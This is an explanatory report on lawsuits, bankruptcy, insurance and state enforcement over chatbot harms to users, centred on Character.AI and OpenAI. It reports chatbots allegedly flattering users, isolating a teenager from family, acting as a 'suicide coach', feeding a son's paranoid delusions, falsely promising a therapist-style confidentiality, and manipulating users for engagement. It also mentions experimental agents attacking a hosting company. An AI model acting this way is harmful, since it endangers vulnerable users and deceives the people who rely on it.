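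Advertising may reward long chatbot conversations less than it rewards time spent on social media. A shoe company gains more from reaching someone who asks which running shoes to buy than someone who talks for hours about loneliness, and many advertisers would rather not appear beside a conversation about suicide. But personal conversations also reveal what people want, which gives chatbot companies a new reason to encourage them. The advertising settings disappeared when testers upgraded to paid accounts, so researchers could send the same prompts to free and paid accounts to test whether ChatGPT does more to prolong conversations with free users.

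## Lawsuits by injured users and their families

OpenAI and Character.AI often introduced safeguards soon after a family sued, but as of late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for harming a user. The companies were therefore responding to the cost and embarrassment of the lawsuits and to the chance of losing, which depends on what the plaintiffs can prove.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

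Most of the families make two main claims. The first, design defect, is that ChatGPT or a companion app was a dangerously designed product. It usually falls under strict liability, so the family does not have to show that the company was careless. The second, negligence, requires proof that the company owed the user a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. For both, the family must also prove that the company's conduct caused an injury that money can compensate.

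Chatbots are hard to fit into this law because strict liability applies only to products. Judges developed it for things like cars and water heaters, and they generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. For that reason, courts have rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. A chatbot seems more like a product because it is software that a company designs and sells, but it harms people mainly through what it writes.

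The family must then show that the design was defective. Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California, whose Supreme Court set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Parents who thought their child had a homework helper have a good argument under the first test. Under the second, OpenAI can argue that hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, but the fair comparison is with a safer ChatGPT rather than with no chatbot.

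Families can use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence that a safer design was possible. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed this kind of evidence in strict-liability cases. But experts may disagree about whether a new version is safer, as outside testers did about GPT-5.

Damages are easy to show when someone has died or spent weeks in a psychiatric hospital, but much harder when a chatbot has encouraged someone to stay angry with a sister. No lawyer would take the second kind of case for a share of the award, so lawsuits do little about everyday flattery, though they can address some of the rare, severe harms that customers overlook.

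### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In Florida, for example, a defendant who otherwise has no duty to prevent a person's self-harm can acquire that duty by taking custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. A chatbot company does not have this kind of custody of its users.

Many chatbot users who die by suicide were already in danger before they used one. A family that sues has to show that their relative would probably have lived without the chatbot, and statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose that in a large group of distressed users, 10 would have died without the chatbot and 15 die after using it. The chatbot caused five deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in three. Civil courts require a chance above one in two, so all 15 families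 would lose if they had no other evidence. If 25 people died instead, the chance would be 60% and all 25 families could win, including the 10 whose relatives would have died anyway.

Nobody has such figures for chatbots, so the cases depend on individual histories. The families have an advantage that plaintiffs in other product cases seldom have, because the chatbot's replies are recorded word for word. A transcript can show that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from telling a parent, that it repeatedly recommended a crisis line, or both.

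### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major test was a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months and believed that a character based on *Game of Thrones* was real. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his problems. Sewell killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

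The companies asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). On 21 May 2025, she let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not find that the app had caused Sewell's death.

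Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design and not from the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design faults included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, reporting tools, and a way for users to block indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these faults.

Conway also held that the companies could owe a duty despite the usual rule on suicide. Garcia accepted that they never had physical custody of Sewell and could cite no authority for extending custody to an app. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. Garcia's allegation that the companies knew the risks when they released the app was enough to establish that duty.

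Claims for failure to warn and deceptive practices also survived, but Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Google remained a defendant as an alleged component supplier and accomplice, which mattered because it could pay far larger damages than a start-up could. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the reasoning for keeping Google in the case could make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever other companies build with it. Suppliers might then stop sharing their models, leaving fewer competitors in the industry.

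Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury, and the court dismissed it but allowed 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The two companies also agreed to settle other suits over injuries to underage users, including a second teenager's suicide, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

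### Free speech and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment, which limits the power of American courts and governments to punish speech, protected its users' right to receive what its characters said. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech.

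Conway drew on an opinion about social media by Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice about what to say. If the owners leave an AI to decide what counts as hateful, it is less clear that any person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

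Goldman says it is plainly wrong to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech, because words strung together are speech no matter who or what produced them. He rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, since nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the Constitution forbids the government to require them. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though the Court did not decide whether states can require them for chatbots.

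Sycophancy is hard to classify under Conway's distinction between design and content. A company can call flattery content because it consists of words. But OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up ratings and to release a version that testers had found slightly off look like design choices. Conway's list of design faults also included human mannerisms such as "Uhm", which are words too. If other courts define design more narrowly, families could sue over missing age checks and weak parental controls but not over the flattery itself, and companies would have less reason to reduce it.

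Conway's order does not bind other judges. An appeals court might have resolved some of these questions, but the case settled before one could rule. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

Technology companies have another defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. People therefore usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The law protects a chatbot company less well, because the company's own model writes the replies. Neither the users who write the prompts nor the people whose writing trained the model composed the harmful reply, although a company could argue that their contributions make it someone else's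 information. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died that April. They alleged that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

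OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company said his chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. These facts matter but don't decide the case, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still make a suicide more likely in other replies, and a teenager already at risk may be the one whom a bad reply harms most.

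OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, noting that its terms forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer. The foreseeability argument looks weak, since OpenAI had learned of the danger from Gretchen Krueger's tests in 2020. A website's terms are also unlikely to deter someone who is suicidal.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Their lawyers asked for one judge to handle these cases and the Raines' case together. A judge agreed on 3 February 2026, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases into one proceeding, No. 5431.

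The lawyers' petition alleges that the features that optimize ChatGPT for engagement are design defects: its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its "heightened sycophancy", its insistence on continuing conversations and its availability at any hour. Many users value these same features. A jury might accept a chatbot that remembers someone's work projects but not one that uses their grief to keep them talking.

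OpenAI supported coordinating the cases before one judge, while the Raines opposed it. Coordination saves both sides from repeating the same arguments in each case, and every family can use the same evidence about GPT-4o. But it can delay a case that is further along, as the Raines' was. The order paused all the cases, including theirs, until a new judge took over, and until then it barred further arguments over whether the complaints were legally valid.

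The proceeding had grown to about two dozen lawsuits by July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date had been reported, nor any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its replies are protected speech. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift.

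One of the newest cases avoids part of the dispute about causation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations in which, his family says, ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI cannot point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam Raine. But it could still argue that Habib's family may not have known everything he was going through, or that he may have sought out gloomy philosophy because he was already unhappy.

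Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions about her. The son's estate has sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the heirs' case in state court was not a reason to drop the estate's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These cases bear on whether markets correct harms, because the victims were not customers and could not have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

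### How much damages deter

Deterrence is the effect of expected penalties or damages on how much care a company takes. In principle, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to compensate. But many injured people never sue. They may not connect the injury with the chatbot, or may find a lawsuit too painful or expensive.

Suppose each serious injury does $10 million of harm, and 5% of the injured people sue and win that amount. The company then pays an average of $0.5 million per injury. To make it pay for all the harm, courts would have to award each winner 20 times the harm, or $200 million. If half of those who sued lost, the company would pay an average of $0.25 million per injury, and each award would have to be 40 times the harm, or $400 million.

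This gap can change a company's decision. In a hypothetical case, making a chatbot less flattering would prevent ten such injuries a year, or $100 million of harm, but cost the company $20 million in lost subscriptions. Society would benefit from the change, but the company would save only $5 million in damages and so would lose money by making it. If half of the injured people sued and won, the company would save $50 million and gain from the change.

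Juries can add punitive damages when a company has behaved especially badly. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If only 5% of injuries lead to a lawsuit, damages alone are therefore unlikely to make up for the cases that are never brought.

The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many people chatbots have seriously injured. If ChatGPT had injured 660 people badly enough to support a claim, the 33 coordinated suits would represent 5% of them. If each of the 33 plaintiffs won $10 million, OpenAI would owe $330 million. That is a large sum, but it is roughly what 1.4 million ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay in a year, and OpenAI has more than a billion users.

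A lawsuit burdens a company beyond any damages it has to pay. The company must also pay lawyers, its executives must testify, and a dead teenager's chat history hurts its reputation more than a fine does. Altman is also a defendant in the coordinated cases. These burdens begin long before a verdict, so the figures above understate the pressure on the company.

Lawsuits can also deter companies too much. If juries hold companies liable for every suicide by a chatbot user, companies may make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all. That could hurt people who now find such conversations helpful, and they would have no one to sue.

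### Settlements, arbitration and internal documents

A private settlement can give a family money sooner and spare it a trial, but the public learns little from it. It produces no verdict that another court could follow, and the evidence may stay private. Law360 reports that an Orlando law firm that claimed a share of the fees in *Garcia* complained to the court that it had not been kept informed about the settlement. A company can also settle its weakest cases and take its strongest to trial, so that the public record makes it look better than it deserves.

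Arbitration is even more private, because a paid arbitrator hears the dispute instead of a judge and jury, usually in a closed hearing. OpenAI's terms of use require American users to arbitrate most disputes, but this gives the company limited protection against the families' claims. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, parents may be suing over their own loss, and someone like Suzanne Adams never accepted the terms. Microsoft, which the Adams heirs are also suing, failed in September 2026 to force some ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. An adult who survives a delusion and sues in their own name would find arbitration harder to avoid.

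Another advantage of open litigation is discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. According to the petition in San Francisco, this will involve terabytes of data and many depositions. Families might learn what OpenAI's A/B tests showed about return visits, which warnings its staff gave and what a safer version would have cost, none of which outsiders can find out by testing the chatbot.

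Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Sworn testimony and company emails could show who is right.

Much of this evidence may never become public, because courts often let companies keep business records confidential and families have privacy to protect. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, and the Raines later chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

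### Whether lawsuits have worked without a verdict

Defenders of litigation can argue that it has already worked. The lawsuits put pressure on both companies while legislators were still debating, and each early success made the next suit more likely. Goldman predicted in 2025 that the *Garcia* order would encourage more cases, and the Raines sued three months later. Law firms also warned their business clients about the risk of being sued. McGuireWoods's *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), for example, told developers to watch how courts handled the new claims.

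The strongest evidence that lawsuits lead companies to make chatbots safer is how quickly OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. OpenAI later described further safeguards in a post on its mental health work, which also gave news of the coordinated lawsuits. Some of its safety work was already under way, so the lawsuits probably sped up changes more than they prompted new ones.

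But a company that wants to avoid lawsuits will concentrate on the behaviour most likely to cause one. Few people will sue because a chatbot was too agreeable, and a company can easily show a jury that it warned a parent. That may be why ChatGPT for Teens sent parents faster alerts about self-harm but remained just as friendly in ordinary conversations.

Lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for harm. If employees write a memo saying that a model is dangerously sycophantic, a family's lawyer can use it to prove that the company knew. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning helps researchers, but it also makes it harder for the company to call such conversations unforeseeable. A company that never measured the problem would have less to hand over in discovery. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a company can be liable for dangers it should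 have known about, but that would be harder to prove without the company's own figures.

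## When the company cannot pay: Character.AI's bankruptcy and insurance

The threat of damages can make a company careful only if it can pay them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and other parents. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision.

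### Why Character.AI ran out of money

In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to bring in enough cash. The news site 404 Media reported figures from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams.

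| Item | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. In 2026, computing and pay alone cost about $9.5 million a month. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak and the company had paid no lawyers, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month. It had already moved to cheaper chips, stopped developing its own models from scratch, cut staff and introduced advertising.

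But many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. In 2025 Character.AI's executives were discussing raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Lawsuits may have scared investors away, although the losses and the founders' departure to Google were also good reasons not to invest. The ban on open-ended chats for under-18s probably reduced the company's revenue, but it also reduced its computing costs.

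High costs therefore look like the main cause of the bankruptcy, and legal pressure probably hastened it. For other chatbot companies, it is a clearer warning about computing costs than about harming users.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company tends to take too little care, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

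Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm, and $8 million of safeguards would cut the chance to 4%. The safeguards would prevent $12 million of harm on average, so they are worth buying. But under strict liability, a company with assets of $45 million, roughly the cash that buyers offered for Character.AI's assets in December, would save an average of only $2.7 million (6% of $45 million), because it can't lose more than it has. The safeguards would pay for themselves only if the company had more than about $133 million to lose.

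Negligence law does somewhat better, because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if someone is hurt. If the safeguards count as reasonable care, buying them removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay. Any company with more than $80 million would then buy them, but a company with $45 million still would not.

Character.AI had once been worth far more, with investors valuing it at $1 billion in 2023. Google made its $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Employees were already worried about how the chatbots affected children, according to The Information's *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*. Much of Google's money went to buying out the company's investors, so the company could not use that money to compensate anyone. A company can become unable to pay damages after the harm has begun and some of its owners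 have cashed out.

Plaintiffs can respond by suing people with more money, as Garcia did. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders. But plaintiffs must then prove that the additional defendants were themselves responsible, which is harder than proving a case against the company that ran the app.

A bankrupt company normally pays its secured lenders and the costs of the case first. Injured users with claims against the company itself share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If it owed exactly $50 million to ordinary creditors and juries awarded another $50 million to injured users, $45 million would pay everyone 45 cents on the dollar, before subtracting the costs of the case.

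Character.AI's behaviour only partly fits Shavell's theory. The company imposed the ban for minors when it was already losing heavily and, by his reasoning, should have had little reason to be careful. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its measures more conservative than those of its peers. It still needed investors or a buyer, its managers had reputations that would outlast it, and regulators could restrict its business however little money it had.

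### The sale and the users' chats

The bankruptcy created a new danger for users, because the company was selling their conversations along with the app. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that some users had told characters posing as therapists or doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. When consumer groups tested the app, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

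Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that this only reserved their right to object later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the states set nine conditions for a buyer and that the standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. Judge Brendan Shannon had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

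There were two main bidders. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, a deal that would not keep the app running. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app, the brand, the models and the users' data. It had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. It was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

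In the signed contract, Character.AI made promises to the buyer about privacy consents, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments covering privacy or safety after the sale. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) reports that the contract also required a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users.

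In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms, or at least to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling that data and that a buyer could not run the app without the safeguards that state laws require. The states separately objected to Disney's licence, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

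Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a much higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

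The new terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. This change followed the states' objection by about a week, so their pressure probably helped. The price rose despite the exclusion. The accounts that move may still include those of teenagers who registered as adults. Adults' chats will go to the new owner. Character.AI says the new owner wants them so that users can continue their conversations, and is committed to keeping the existing safety and privacy standards. Disney has said it will hire most of the staff, so the new owner may have to find other people to maintain the safeguards.

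The sale also separates the app from the claims of people it may already have hurt. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company was selling its assets "free and clear" of such claims, and the November contract required a finding that the buyer had no liability for earlier conversations. This is normal in bankruptcy and can help injured users, because a buyer will pay more for an app without lawsuits and the money goes to creditors. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, remains liable for its own conduct. But it is a newly formed company whose backer would not normally have to pay its debts, so the next injured user could face another defendant with little money.

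### Whether users leave or move elsewhere

If the sale goes through, most adult users will not have to switch to another service. Minors lost open-ended chats a year earlier, but there is no good public record of where they went.

Users had many other apps to choose from. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that Chai, a rival, has more than 10 million users and keeps its costs down partly by running smaller models. Switching could reduce harm in some cases, since De Freitas and colleagues found less emotional manipulation in Chai than in Character.AI, though they found more in PolyBuzz.

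Suppose Character.AI had closed, 40% of its users had given up companion chatbots, and the other 60% had moved to other apps. Total harm would have fallen unless those apps were more than about 1.7 times as harmful per user as Character.AI. So a closure can reduce harm even if most users move to somewhat worse apps, but it can increase harm if regulators drive out a relatively careful company and leave careless ones alone.

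Small and foreign apps are harder to hold to account. A family can sue a foreign company such as MiniMax, the Shanghai developer of the companion app Talkie, but may struggle to collect damages if the company's assets are abroad. As computing gets cheaper, a few people with almost no money to lose can also launch a companion app on a freely available model. Apple and Google can still remove such apps from their stores, and that threat may deter developers more than a lawsuit would. But the two companies can do little about websites, or about people who run a companion on their own computers.

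### How insurance could help

Liability insurance can make a small company pay for risk before anyone gets hurt. In the earlier example, an insurer covering the full $200 million would expect to pay out $20 million on average without the safeguards and $8 million with them. If premiums matched those amounts, spending $8 million on safeguards would cut the company's premium by $12 million. Insurers could also test chatbots with simulated users in crisis and refuse to cover companies whose chatbots do badly. A policy can also keep paying injured people after the company goes bankrupt.

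But companies with too little money to pay for the harm they might cause have the least reason to buy insurance. Without cover, the $45 million company expects to lose only $4.5 million, so it would be foolish to spend $8 million on safeguards and pay a premium of even $8 million. This is why Shavell and other economists have considered making liability insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. However, if insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, all would pay the same premium, and an insured company would have less reason to be careful than one risking its own $45 million.

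Chatbots are also hard to insure because insurers have no jury verdicts yet to help them estimate what a claim is worth, and because many people could be injured at once. Car accidents mostly happen independently of each other, but OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 reached ChatGPT's users within two days. Like lawsuits, premiums would do little to reduce everyday flattery.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One applies to bodily injury, the harm at issue when a family sues over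 a death. Policies that insure technology companies against professional errors often exclude bodily injury too, so a chatbot company could have no cover for the most serious claims.

AI exclusions can help insurers price risk if companies then have to buy separate cover, because customers who make nothing dangerous would no longer share the cost. There is a small market for such cover. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling policies developed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses an AI model beforehand, and the policy covers losses if the model later performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with safety standards and audits. Both mainly serve businesses worried about errors by their AI tools, and such errors are easier to measure than a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

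Even large companies may have less insurance than they need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would not quite cover payments of $10 million each to 33 plaintiffs. OpenAI could pay the rest itself, but the developer of a small companion app could not. Legislators could require such developers to carry insurance, and app stores could ask for proof of it before listing their apps, a check that would also reach foreign developers. The cost might keep out some careful newcomers as well as careless ones, especially while insurers have so few claims to base their prices on.

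## Consumer-protection suits by American states

Families sue only after a serious injury, and a careless company may lack the money or insurance to pay them. A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, can act earlier under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2026 at least eleven states sued Character.AI or OpenAI over alleged harm to chatbot users.

### What a state has to prove

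A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim or leaves out a fact in a way likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

Suppose a company promises parents an alert if their child tells its chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the alerts often fail. A family suing over a death has to show that a working alert would probably have saved the child. A state only has to show that the promise was misleading and mattered to parents, so it could win even if no child had died. The court can then impose a penalty for each violation and order the company to change its practices.

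A deception claim also avoids much of the free-speech argument. Character.AI's free-speech defence in *Garcia* concerned its characters' words. A state that sues over an advertisement challenges the company's own words, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The company's better defence is that its claim was too vague to mislead anyone. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is much harder to prove false than a claim that parents receive alerts.

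Unfairness claims concern the product itself, so they can revive the free-speech dispute. A state could argue that flattery is unfair because people who mistake a flattering answer for a fair one can't easily avoid the harm, but it would also have to show that the injury was substantial. That would be much easier to show for a teenager's suicide than for the effects of everyday flattery in the experiments, which were mostly on people's opinions and intentions.

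### From letters to lawsuits

Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI in December 2024 over children's privacy and safety, and another in August 2025 over whether the company had deceptively marketed its chatbots as mental health tools. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter urging more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The letter wasn't binding, and the first state lawsuit came a month later.

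| Date in 2026 | State | Defendants | Main legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Kentucky | Character.AI and its founders | Unfair and deceptive practices, misuse of data |
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | Unfair and deceptive practices, with additions in some states |
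| 17 November | Oregon | OpenAI | Misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children |

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'" (Kentucky Lantern, *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). The state seeks a court order against deceptive or unfair practices in the app's design and promotion. The company replied that it had already gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s, according to Legal Reader. That ban took effect six weeks before Kentucky sued, so the suit did not cause it, but a court order could stop the company from reversing the ban. Bankruptcy law generally allows a state to continue such a case but not to collect penalties outside the bankruptcy. Once the app has a new owner, an order against the old company may achieve little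 unless it also binds the buyer.

In its ten-count suit, Florida seeks penalties, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. An executive who might have to pay personally has a reason to be careful that a rich company may lack. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which Reuters reported as a request to bar OpenAI from developing new models. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under consideration.

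Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued in October used the same lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints. Each state sued in its own courts, which lets local juries decide the cases, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. The states want penalties, the deletion of data, and orders that could halt OpenAI's testing of advanced AI until it adopts particular safeguards. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.

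These suits cover much more than engagement-driven harm. They also concern ChatGPT's medical, legal and accounting advice, and an incident in July in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about that attack, not harm to chatbot users. A state could therefore win a large settlement over security or children's data without making ChatGPT any less flattering.

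The Oregon Department of Justice told companies in December 2024 guidance that the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act already applied to AI. In its lawsuit, Oregon uses Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, published only weeks earlier, to argue that OpenAI misled parents about the new protections. If a company announces a safeguard to reassure its critics and the safeguard fails, the announcement can become the basis of another lawsuit. Outside testers therefore have more influence than publicity alone would give them.

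### Flattery as evidence of manipulation

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Arizona calls both features "dark patterns" and alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by hiding their use. Arizona separately alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by designing a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.

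Florida describes the alleged manipulation in more detail. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature, switched on by default, that saves personal details and uses them in later conversations. Florida alleges that this lets ChatGPT simulate a personal connection, which draws people further in and leads them to reveal more about their health, money and relationships. It says children have become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data". It also cites a psychologist's warning that young people who get used to an agreeable chatbot may expect friends, partners and parents never to disagree with them.

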